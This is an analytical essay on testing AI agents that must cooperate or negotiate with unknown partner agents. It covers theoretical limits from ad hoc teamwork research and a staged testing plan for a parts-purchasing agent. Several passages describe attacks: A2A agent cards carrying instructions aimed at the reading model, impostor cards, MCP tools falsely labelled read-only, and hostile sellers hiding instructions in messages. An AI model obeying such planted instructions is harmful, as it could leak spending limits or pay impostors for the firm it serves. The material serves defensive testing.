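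Like the cooperative tests, these all depend on partners that the tester chose. Melting Pot's designers trained the background agents, and the Concordia organisers wrote most of the characters. Microsoft used Gemini 3 Flash as the counterparty in every negotiation. Using a single counterparty makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't show how they would do with a different one. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) has five models play both buyer and seller in all 25 combinations. This adds variety, but the researchers still picked the five models. The people in Project Deal chose their own goods and gave their agents their own instructions, but they all worked for one company and were all represented by Claude models.

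In mixed-motive tests, the tester must also decide what the partners want. In Microsoft's scheduling task, the other person's preferences are the exact reverse of the user's, so the best time for one is the worst for the other. This leaves out cases such as two colleagues who both hate early meetings. An agent tuned on such tasks might learn to distrust any time the other side proposes, and argue against a time that suits both people.

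## What can be inferred when the partner distribution is unknown

In every test described so far, somebody chose the partners. A designer who uses the result to predict how an agent will do in deployment relies on an argument like this one:

1. The agent's average return over the test pool is v.
2. The deployment partners are of the same kinds as the test partners, in about the same proportions.
3. Each kind of partner behaves in deployment as it did in the test.
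4. So the agent's average return in deployment will be about v.

Running more test games gives no evidence about how common each type of partner is in deployment. The equal weights in *JaxAHT* give none either, because they follow common practice rather than a count of real partners.

### How far the average can move

If partner k has weight p(k) in the test pool and q(k) in deployment, the total variation distance between the two distributions is

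TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

The distance between two partner distributions is the share of the weight that would have to move between partners to turn one distribution into the other. If one type makes up half of the test partners and 90 per cent of the deployment partners, and a second type makes up the rest in both cases, the distance is 0.4.

Suppose every return lies between 0 and R. Moving all the weight from a partner with whom the agent earns nothing to one with whom it earns R would change the average by R. Moving only part of the weight changes it by at most that fraction of R, so

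|V(test) − V(deployment)| ≤ R × TV(p, q)

This holds for any agent and any game, but a designer who has never observed q can't calculate the right-hand side.

A designer can still work out what follows from a guess. Suppose an agent's normalised return averages 0.9 in the test. Four fifths of the deployment partners match the test pool exactly, and the other fifth are of kinds that nobody tested. If the agent averages x with that fifth, its true average is

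0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2x = 0.72 + 0.2x

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the true average could be anything from 0.72 to 0.92.

| Untested share of deployment partners | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.855 | 0.905 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The range is lopsided because a high test score can fall much further than it can rise. A designer who needs an average of at least 0.8 can accept an untested share of at most one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

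These figures still assume that the tested kinds of partner keep their relative proportions. If they don't, the range depends on the scores with individual partners. If those scores run from 0.6 to 1.0 and a fifth of the partners are untested, the true average could be anywhere from 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to 1.0.

### Why the worst case doesn't help

Measuring an agent's performance with the worst possible partner avoids guessing at proportions, but it doesn't distinguish a good agent from a useless one, because some partners make success impossible. For example, a cook who stands in the corridor and never moves can keep every teammate's score at zero.

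Regret seems to avoid this problem. An agent's regret with a partner is the best response's return minus the agent's own. No agent can earn more than zero with the cook in the corridor, so the best response also earns zero and the regret is zero. A large regret should then mean that the agent could have done much better with that partner.

An example shows why this isn't enough. Suppose there are K possible partners, each with a different private code, and both players make their first moves at the same time. If the ego agent's first move matches its partner's code, the partner cooperates for the rest of the game and the return is 1. Otherwise the partner stops cooperating and the return is 0.

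The perfect best response to each partner is to open with its code. Each partner also passes Stone and colleagues' competence threshold, because it succeeds when it plays with a copy of itself. If any ego agent opens with code c with probability p(c), its return with the partner that uses code c is at most p(c). These probabilities sum to at most 1, so the agent's average return over the K partners is at most 1/K. With 100 codes, no agent can average more than 0.01, and every agent has a regret of at least 0.99 with some partner. Learning during play doesn't help, because the first move settles the outcome.

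*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with two possible partners. With one partner, the ego agent gets 2 points a round as long as it keeps to one action. With the other, it gets the same for keeping to a different action. After a single wrong move, either partner switches permanently to a safe action worth 1 point a round. The agent can guarantee an average of at most 1.5 points a round with either partner, by picking one of the two actions at random and keeping to it. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that permanent punishment may seem unrealistic between partners who want to cooperate, but they think it reasonable that an agent might retreat to a safe strategy when its partner doesn't behave as expected.

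In this case, the players repeat a game with N actions and score 1 whenever they choose the same action. The partners are more forgiving, in that if the ego agent commits to one action from now on, its long-run average score does not depend on what it did before. Even so, every learning rule does worse in the long run than the best single action with at least one such partner.

The proof builds a partner to defeat a given learner. If the learner always settles on one action eventually, the partner moves at random until the learner has probably settled, then matches only the action that the learner was least likely to choose. If the learner never stops switching, the partner predicts how long the learner will stick with each action and moves at random for slightly longer, so the learner drops each action just before sticking with it would have helped. With ten actions, the regret per round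 can be made arbitrarily close to 0.8 for the learner that settles and 0.9 for the one that keeps switching. For a learner that may do either, the proof guarantees a regret of almost 0.32.

An agent is unlikely to meet such a partner by accident, since the partner needs complete knowledge of the learner. For some learners, a computer may not even be able to carry out the partner's strategy. The private-code example is more worrying in practice because its partners know nothing about the ego agent. A program that closes the connection when the first message isn't in its own format behaves much like these partners.

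### What a guarantee has to assume

Any guarantee therefore has to leave some partners out. Researchers use several restrictions, and each one excludes something that an agent could meet.

| Restriction | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Common training method | Every party trains its agent in the same way | A firm that uses another method |
| Reward-defined partners | Partners pursue the game's reward plus limited preferences of their own | Faults and habits that no such reward describes |
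| Bounded adaptation | A trial of fixed length shows how a way of playing will turn out | Partners that weigh the whole history of play |
| Coverage by best responses | The agent can play every response needed and identify its partner in time | Partners that punish a wrong first move |

Cross-play scores rely on the parties using a common method. Treutlein and colleagues prove that if everyone uses other-play with their tie-breaking rule, no party can gain by being the only one to switch. The proof gives each party a reason to keep using the method once the others have adopted it, but it isn't evidence that they have.

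The reward formula from Wang and colleagues discourages private codes, because a partner that walks away gives up the game's own reward. But by limiting strange behaviour, the formula also excludes some of the partners that most worry a designer who doesn't know the deployment distribution.

Loftin and Oliehoek use the term flexibility for a precise form of bounded adaptation. A partner is flexible if, whenever the ego agent sticks to one way of playing for s rounds, the agent's average return over those rounds is within about c/s^r of a fixed long-run value. The constants c and r don't depend on what happened earlier. The agent can therefore try each way of playing for long enough and keep the best, and known algorithms have no long-run regret with flexible partners.

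Some ordinary learners violate the condition. A partner that uses fictitious play chooses the best reply to the mix of actions it has seen so far. If the ego agent has pulled the left lever for 1,000 rounds and then tries the right one for 500, the partner will still be pulling the left one at the end. The ego agent scores nothing in those 500 rounds and may conclude that the right lever is not worth pulling, although the partner would have switched after another 501 rounds. A partner that remembers only the last 50 rounds would not cause this problem.

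Assuming that partners are rational is not enough to guarantee cooperation with them. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies populations that meet two conditions, in games where the players' goals may differ. First, each member learns well enough to do nearly as well as the best fixed action would have done against the moves it faced. Second, any two members paired together reach a result close to an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both of them.

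A newcomer can still fail with such a population, because its members may use a handshake. They open with a few coded moves to signal their preferences to each other, then follow an agreed convention. If they don't recognise the opening, they fall back on a cautious learning rule. With ten possible moves and a two-move handshake, a newcomer with no information has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing it. The private-code problem can therefore arise even when partners are rational and work well with one another.

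### Covering every best response

The restriction that comes closest to removing the need for a distribution is on what the agent can do. Stone and colleagues compared an ad hoc agent to a toolbox, with a tool for each class of teammate and a method for recognising the class. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) formalised this idea in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response.

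This set can be far smaller than the set of partners, since partners that behave differently may need the same policy from the agent. If an agent can play every policy in the set and accurately tell which one its partner needs, it will do as well as possible with every partner, however common each type of partner is.

Both conditions are hard to meet. In the private-code example, the minimum coverage set has K policies, one for each opening. An agent could easily learn all of them and still average only 1/K, because it has to choose before seeing anything its partner does. The result applies fully only when the agent can identify its partner without any loss. If identification takes ten rounds out of a thousand and mistakes are reversible, the loss is small.

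Finding the set is also hard. Rahman and colleagues note that listing the best response to every partner is intractable because there are infinitely many partners. Their method, L-BRDiv, searches for a chosen number of partner-response pairs in which each response does better with its own partner than the other responses do. In a foraging game with three objects, the full set has six policies, one for each order in which the objects can be collected. The method found five of the six in three of four training runs and four in the other. It found the full set in three simpler games.

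The earlier methods tested did worse in some games because they look for partners that fail with each other's best responses. In one game, two agents walk to corners of a grid and earn 10 points for meeting at corner A, 8 for meeting at corner C, and 6 if one goes to each. A search for incompatible partners can miss the partner that heads for C, because an agent going to A still earns 6 points with it. Partly compatible partners like this one may be common in deployment.

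Rahman and colleagues could count the missing policies only because they knew the full set. In deployment, nobody knows how many policies the full set contains, so a designer who has found four out of six can't tell that two are missing. The researchers also hid information about the partner from the agents in their experiments, which prevented partners from detecting an unfamiliar teammate and sabotaging it. They argue that real teammates may do this and that a general method should account for it, but these results don't show how well their method would work against such teammates.

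### When the agent's guesses about its partner are wrong

An agent that tries to identify its partner usually chooses from a list of possible behaviours. It gives each one a probability, updates these probabilities as it watches the partner act, and plans for the most likely behaviours. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) examines what happens when the list is wrong.

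An agent's predictions eventually become accurate if its partner has one fixed type of behaviour and the agent gives that type some probability at the start. If the type isn't among the agent's hypotheses, the probabilities show only which wrong hypothesis fits best. For example, an agent might start with two equally probable hypotheses, one giving a certain move a 2 per cent chance and the other 1 per cent. If the partner makes that move ten times in a row, the agent will be 99.9 per cent sure of the first hypothesis, although both fit the partner's behaviour very badly.

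An agent can succeed even when all its hypotheses about its partner are wrong. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner alternates between left and right, and the agent has to choose the same side as the partner once. The agent considers two hypotheses, "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Both are wrong about half the time, but the agent still succeeds by its second move. But if its only hypothesis is "right, left, repeated", it chooses the wrong side every time and never finishes, even though it always expects its next move to succeed.

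Albrecht and colleagues prove several conditions under which an agent with wrong hypotheses about its partners still completes its task. The strongest condition guarantees that the agent is as likely to finish within any given time as one that knows the partners' true behaviour. But checking this condition requires knowing that behaviour, so a designer can't check it when the partners are unknown.

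An agent's starting guess about how common each partner behaviour is can affect its payoffs, even when its list of possible behaviours includes the true one. Albrecht and colleagues tested this in 78 simple games. The agent often identified the partner's behaviour within three to five rounds, but different starting probabilities still led to different payoffs much later, because the first few moves had already influenced how the partner would respond. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced this effect and sometimes increased it.

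An agent can also test during play whether a hypothesis about its partner is true. The method from Albrecht and colleagues generates moves from the hypothesis, scores how well these and the partner's real moves fit it, and rejects the hypothesis if the real moves fit unusually badly. When partners chose moves at random from changing probabilities, the method was nearly 100 per cent accurate under most ways of scoring the fit. When partners reacted to the agent, it usually accepted true hypotheses but had mixed success in rejecting false ones.

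The failures occurred because the agent's moves never prompted the behaviour that would have exposed the error. For example, an agent that always cooperates cannot distinguish a partner that retaliates from one that never does. An agent made to move at random detected many more false hypotheses, although it still missed many when the partners were small neural networks. Random probing is risky outside a simulation, since a single wrong probe ends cooperation with a private-code partner. Even so, rejecting a hypothesis is useful because the agent can then stop relying on its plan and choose a safer one.

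### Partners that change because of the agent

So far, the deployment distribution has been unknown but fixed. It may also depend on which agent the designer releases, because other firms can study a popular agent and adjust their own. The average return then becomes

V(π) = Σ q_π(k) × J(π, k)

where q_π(k) is partner k's weight once others have reacted to π. Even a perfect survey before release would measure the wrong distribution.

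In the lever game, this can change which lever an agent should pull. The 0.9 lever is the better choice only if more than about 11 per cent of strangers pull it too. If a survey finds that 5 per cent do, an agent does better by pulling a 1.0 lever, which would average 0.106. But if releasing an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever led other firms to switch until half of all partners pulled it, that agent would average 0.45.

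Reactions to an agent can also worsen its results. An agent that gives way in every dispute may do well with the partners that exist at its release, then do badly once their owners notice that pushing harder works. Because the partners change between games, a test in which they learn only within a game wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Comparing agents without knowing the proportions

These limits apply to predicting an agent's score, but choosing between two agents requires less information. The difference between their averages is

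V(A) − V(B) = Σ q(k) × [J(A, k) − J(B, k)]

If A does at least as well as B with every plausible partner, every term is zero or positive, so A is at least as good under any mixture of those partners, even if the designer doesn't know q. This is the best reply to the claim that results from a test pool give no information about deployment.

The argument even tolerates some untested partners. Suppose A leads by at least g with every tested partner and could trail by as much as R with the others. If the untested share is u, A is still better as long as

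(1 − u) × g > u × R, or u < g / (g + R)

When returns are normalised to run from 0 to 1, two agents' returns with an untested partner can differ by at most 1. An agent that leads another by 0.2 with the tested partners is therefore sure to have the higher average return in deployment if fewer than one partner in six is untested. For a lead of 0.05, the share must be below one in 21.

However, one agent rarely does better than another with every partner. Agents A and B, described earlier, each did better with one type. In the private-code example, an agent that wastes none of its first moves can improve its chances with one code only by lowering them with another. Chance errors also make it harder to observe an advantage with every partner. If A really is better with all 20 partners and each comparison has a 95 per cent chance of showing it, all 20 comparisons will show it only 36 per cent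 of the time.

The argument also holds only if both agents would face the same mixture of partners. If other firms would react differently to A than to B, A could do better than B with every partner and still earn less overall, because its release attracted partners that are harder to work with.

### What records of deployment can add

Another reply is that designers can learn about deployment partners from logs, which operators usually keep and which contain real partners in roughly their real proportions. If a designer examines 300 independently drawn partners and more than 1 per cent of the population is of an untested kind, the chance of finding no such partners is less than 5 per cent. If 1 per cent of partners are of an untested kind and the tested kinds appear in the same proportions as in the pool, the agent that averaged 0.9 in the test will average at least 0.89 in deployment.

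Logs can also reveal conventions. If they show that 70 per cent of private-code partners use the same code, an agent that opens with it will average 0.7 instead of 1/K. If partners also identify their maker before the first move, the agent may be able to look up the right code every time.

*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, by Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), left open whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with any member of a population of rational, mutually compatible agents. A 2024 study by Loftin and colleagues gives a partly positive answer for an agent that has records of the members playing with one another. The agent imitates a member in the opening moves until the two players are doing well together. It then commits to a strategy chosen so that a partner learning in its own interest does about as well as it would with another member. The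 records must cover the opening but not the whole game, which greatly reduces the number of records needed.

Even with two actions, two possible sets of preferences and a three-move opening, the formula requires about 600,000 recorded games to reduce the error due to imperfect imitation to 0.1. That guarantee is cautious, and far fewer games might be enough for a real population with only a few common openings. But if the population's members learn well and don't cooperate efficiently with one another, even unlimited records may not be enough. If they cooperate but may respond to a mistake in any way, the newcomer has to copy them almost perfectly.

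Records are less reliable for judging an agent that would have acted differently from the one in the log. Loftin and Oliehoek distinguish comparisons that hold the partner's moves fixed from those that account for how the partner would have reacted. For example, a record of the earlier data-sharing game might show two copying players sharing in all ten rounds. If a tester replays the partner's recorded moves, an agent that always withholds appears to earn 50 points, but it would earn only 14 with the real partner.

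## Testing an agent that will meet unknown agents in deployment

Suppose a manufacturer wants an AI agent to buy replacement machine parts. The agent will bargain with sellers' agents built by many firms, and nobody can list those agents in advance. The manufacturer can still make a narrow claim about its agent, test that claim, and limit the damage if the claim is wrong.

The seven steps below are one way to test such an agent. Researchers have tried several of them separately, mostly in games and simulated markets. The combination and most of the advice on release and fallbacks are inferences from that work, not documented practice. There is little evidence from real use, and of the studies described so far, the closest to a field test is Anthropic's Project Deal, a market among colleagues.

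### Step 1: State the claim and the unacceptable outcomes

"The agent works well with other agents" is too vague to test. A better claim is that, with sellers of the kinds tested, the agent saves at least 5 per cent on list prices and breaks a purchasing rule with fewer than 5 per cent of sellers. The rules name the outcomes that the manufacturer won't accept:

- paying more than the limit for an order
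- telling a seller what the limit is
- paying an impostor
- ordering something that nobody asked for.

An average is a suitable measure when losses are small and reversible, because good deals make up for bad ones, but a failure rate is more suitable when a single bad deal could cause a serious loss. The purchasing agent should be tested on both, because an agent that never buys anything breaks no rules and would do well on failure rate alone.

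The manufacturer must also decide whether to measure the failure rate by number of sellers or by spending. If one seller in 50 receives 30 per cent of the spending, an agent that fails only with that seller has a failure rate of 2 per cent by sellers and 30 per cent by spending. The first figure shows how well the agent copes with a variety of sellers, while the second is closer to what the firm could lose. Fixing the thresholds before the first test prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the results.

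### Step 2: List what can be known about the sellers

Past orders show which sellers the firm has used and how much it spent with each. Communication standards add some information about the sellers' agents, but most of it is what the sellers claim about themselves.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for messages between agents from different firms. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project. An agent offering a service publishes an agent card, a file that gives its name, skills, address and login requirements. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data, such as a seller's stock list.

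| Information | What it tells the buyer | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The seller's claimed identity and skills | Whether the claims are true |
| Valid signature on the card | The holder of a particular key signed this exact card | Whether that organisation deserves trust |
| Program name sent through MCP | The name and version the sender claims | Whether the sender is that program |
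| MCP tool label | The claimed effect of a tool, such as "only reads data" | What the tool really does |
| MCP authorisation | Which server issued a permission | How the other side will behave |

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing a card optional. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes one attack in which an impostor copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, and another in which the card's description contains instructions aimed at the language model that reads it. Checking the signature can show that somebody has altered a card, but the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. Ghumare also notes that A2A has no standard registry of agents and no fixed meanings for skills, so two sellers may both list "price negotiation" and do different things.

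The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions and recommends that programs identify themselves with every message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). However, the protocol doesn't verify the names they give, and its specification warns against relying on them for security decisions. A purchasing agent that recognised a returning seller by its reported name would be easy to fool. Tool labels have the same weakness, because an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and then delete files with it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The authorisation rules are stricter because credentials stay tied to the server that issued them, which makes it harder to misuse a permission elsewhere, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

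Neither standard reveals how a seller's agent was trained or what it is trying to achieve. A2A is designed to let agents work together without showing one another their plans or internal state. A tester can therefore use a card to help sort sellers into groups, but still needs to play against them.

Many sellers may not offer even this much. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that published an agent card, but a program following the standard could read the cards of only ten. The Agentic AI Foundation lists more than 150 organisations as supporters, so support is a poor measure of use. Davidson and colleagues point out that nobody can force other parties' agents to follow a protocol.

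Government work on agent identity doesn't yet cover unknown agents from outside an organization. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project for NIST, the US standards institute, that would apply existing identity standards to agents inside a company. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026), and NIST has continued the work with posts such as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). An official said the US government has no unified system of its own for identifying agents across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

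The manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing whom its agent deals with. If it approves 40 suppliers and tests with all 40 of their agents, it knows who the partners will be, although any supplier may later update its agent. The manufacturer's agent would then miss better offers from other suppliers. It could take those offers in an open market, but the tests would support a much weaker claim about how it will perform.

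### Step 3: Assemble families of sellers

A family is a group of partners that probably share habits because they have the same developer, language model or training method. For the purchasing agent, the families might be:

- programs that follow fixed pricing rules
- agents built on one company's language model, with a separate family for each company
- agents trained with extra rewards, for instance for closing a deal quickly
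- agents that independent teams built without seeing the purchasing agent
- faulty agents that freeze, repeat themselves or lose messages
- hostile agents that lie, hide instructions in their messages or fix prices together.

Hostile partners need to be developed separately, because the reward-based method from Wang and colleagues deliberately avoids sabotage. NIST's draft classification of attacks on agent systems (2026), open for comment until 18 December, could help a tester decide which kinds of attack to include.

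Adding another seller to an existing family takes little work, since it may need only a new prompt or random seed. Adding a new family takes more work but gives much more information about how the agent will handle unfamiliar sellers. Real suppliers' agents are the most realistic partners, but suppliers may refuse to take part or may send a version that behaves better than the one they use for ordinary sales.

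### Step 4: Hold out whole families

To test the agent on an unfamiliar family of sellers, the developers must build and tune it without any seller from that family. With six families, they can do this six times, leaving out a different family each time.

Suppose the agent obtains 90 per cent of the possible savings with new sellers from familiar families. When each of the six families is left out of training in turn, the agent obtains 88, 86, 85, 83, 80 and 48 per cent with sellers from the missing family. The average falls to 78 per cent, but most of the drop comes from one family. The manufacturer should report all six figures and find out why the agent did so poorly with the last family.

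Rotation takes six builds. Sealing one family and using it once, just before release, takes less work, but the result then depends heavily on which family the tester sealed. Rotation also works less well when the agent is a set of instructions for a commercial language model, because the engineers can't forget what they learned from a family after deleting it from their files. Asking an outside group to create the sealed family avoids that problem, but nobody can remove similar sellers from the model's training text.

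If two families of partners use the same language model, leaving out only one still lets the agent practise with partners similar to those in the test. Wang and colleagues note that removing overlapping partners can also spoil a controlled comparison. If one candidate agent practised with family A and another with family B, removing each agent's familiar partners means the two agents take different tests. Developers can prevent this by leaving the same family out of the development of both agents.

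### The sample-size trap

Suppose the agent breaks no rules with 60 sellers. If its true failure rate is f and the sellers are independent, the chance of seeing no failures with n sellers is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 independent sellers, the bound is about 4.9 per cent, just under the manufacturer's threshold. But if the 60 sellers come from six developers, and all sellers from the same developer behave alike, the tester has made only six independent observations.

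| What the tester counts | Number | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 negotiations with each of 60 sellers | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Sellers | 60 | 4.9% |
| Developers | 6 | 39% |

The 39 per cent figure is the highest failure rate that six clean results can't rule out, not an estimate of how often the agent fails. If sellers from one developer are similar but not identical, the bound lies between 4.9 and 39 per cent. The 0.05 per cent figure is wrong for this purpose because repeating a negotiation with the same seller gives no information about a different seller.

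If each developer's sellers are alike, testing 100 more sellers from the same six developers leaves the bound at 39 per cent. Testing sellers from 23 more developers, again without a failure, would bring it just below 10 per cent. Getting it below 5 per cent would take 59 developers in total.

A tester who has seen no failures can't check whether sellers from one developer fail together, but can compare the prices those sellers accept or their replies to the same offer. If these vary much less within a developer than between developers, the tester should treat the developer as the unit. Davidson and colleagues took a similar precaution in one analysis of their maze study, where they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole pairings of agents instead of treating every conversation as independent.

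Both bounds hold only for sellers drawn the same way as those tested. If the manufacturer asked suppliers to volunteer, the firms that agreed may have better agents than those that refused, and the formula doesn't account for that.

### Step 5: Search for sellers on which the agent fails

A sample of 60 sellers will probably miss a failure that affects one seller in a thousand, so the tester should also look for failures deliberately. One method is to train or instruct a selling agent to keep changing its tactics until it makes the purchasing agent break a rule. People can also search for failures. They are slower but may think of tricks that an automated search doesn't try.

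An unrestricted search finds the most failures, but many may involve sellers that would never exist. Allowing only moves that a real seller could make, such as sending messages and changing prices, produces more useful results. The tester should also check that a simple buyer with hand-written rules can cope with each seller the search finds, to rule out sellers that refuse every offer from everyone.

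These failures don't belong in the failure rate, because the tester searched for them. After the developers fix one, they need to search again, since the agent may have learned to resist only that exact trick. If a search finds nothing, the tester can plant a known weakness in a copy of the agent and run the same search on it. If the search misses the planted weakness, then finding nothing in the original agent is little evidence that it has no weaknesses.

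### Step 6: Release the agent in stages

Each stage gives the agent more freedom and tests something that the previous one could not.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the manufacturer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Suggests replies while a person does the buying | Whether its suggestions break rules |
| Approval | Bargains, but a person approves every order | How real sellers react to it |
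| Small orders | Buys alone, up to $200 per seller | How it does when nobody checks first |
| Full use | Buys alone, up to the normal limit | Whether sellers change as the stakes rise |

The sample-size calculation helps to set the cap. If the agent deals with 100 new sellers and can lose at most $200 with each, a failure rate of 4.9 per cent means an expected loss of up to $980. At 39 per cent, it is up to $7,800. A manufacturer that can't afford to lose $7,800 should lower the cap or test with more developers first.

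Starting with long-standing suppliers is safer, but a random selection of sellers gives better evidence about the market. A reasonable compromise is to send most early orders to known suppliers and a small share to sellers chosen at random. An agent that succeeds with small orders may still fail with large ones, because a dishonest seller may behave well until the order limit rises. Each increase in the limit should therefore count as a new test.

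The manufacturer also needs a rule for when to stop the agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and strengthening containment before agents resume work. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Their definition of an incident excludes actions that an adversary directed the agent to take, so it wouldn't cover a purchasing agent that followed a seller's hidden instructions. The manufacturer would have to add that case to its rule.

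### Step 7: Watch for sellers unlike those tested

Several signs suggest that the test no longer applies:

- A growing share of orders goes to sellers from developers or model families that the test didn't include.
- A known seller changes its model, its card or the key that signs the card.
- Sellers make moves that none of the tested families made in similar situations.
- Savings fall with one family while staying steady with the others.
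- Prices from several sellers begin to settle just below the agent's limit.
- The manufacturer changes its own agent's model or instructions.

Checking cards and version numbers is quick, but a seller can misreport them. Behaviour is harder to fake, but the evidence may come too late if the seller acts normally until the final payment. Using both makes sense, provided the manufacturer expects false alarms. Suppose 2 per cent of sellers are of an untested kind, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 sellers, it flags 18 of the untested kind and 49 others. Because nearly three quarters of the alarms are false, the first response to one should take little time or money.

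### What the agent can do when it is unsure

| Fallback | When it helps | Cost in lost cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the seller to clarify | The two sides may mean different things | Delay, and some sellers' programs may end the conversation |
| Verify a claim independently | A false claim would be expensive | Honest sellers without proof lose business |
| Limit the commitment | The seller is new and the order can be split | Smaller savings and more deliveries |
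| Hand over to a person | A mistake would be serious or hard to reverse | Staff time, and sellers who won't wait |

A2A supports two of these directly. An agent can pause a task to request missing information or to obtain authorisation, which may come from a person. Ghumare stresses that an agent doesn't gain permission by pausing, and that approval given during one pause doesn't cover later messages in the same task.

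Limits on an agent work best when they are enforced outside it. The MCP post on tool labels repeats a warning from the programmer Simon Willison that data theft becomes possible when an agent can read private data, sees untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. A purchasing agent meets all three conditions whenever it knows its spending limit, reads a seller's message and replies. The post recommends enforcing hard guarantees through controls such as network restrictions, not through labels. For the manufacturer, that means putting the spending cap in the payment system, where no seller's message can change it.

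Fallbacks are expensive enough that developers avoid them. According to the same post, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation requests as friction, and prefer to restrict what the agent can reach. Whether a handover is worth its cost depends on the failure rate. Suppose a good deal saves $40 and a bad one loses $1,000. A handover costs $15 in staff time, one seller in five leaves before the person replies, and the person catches every bad deal. The expected gains are

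acting alone: 40(1 − f) − 1,000f

handing over: 0.8 × 40(1 − f) − 15

These are equal when the failure rate, f, is about 2.3 per cent. A test with 60 independent sellers and no failures can't rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. That would take about 130 sellers. Until then, a cautious manufacturer might hand over every deal with a new seller and let the agent act alone only with sellers it knows well.

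Testers should also measure the agent's fallbacks. An agent that hands every deal to a person will never break a purchasing rule, so the failure rate means little unless testers also report how many deals the agent completed alone and how many honest sellers it lost.
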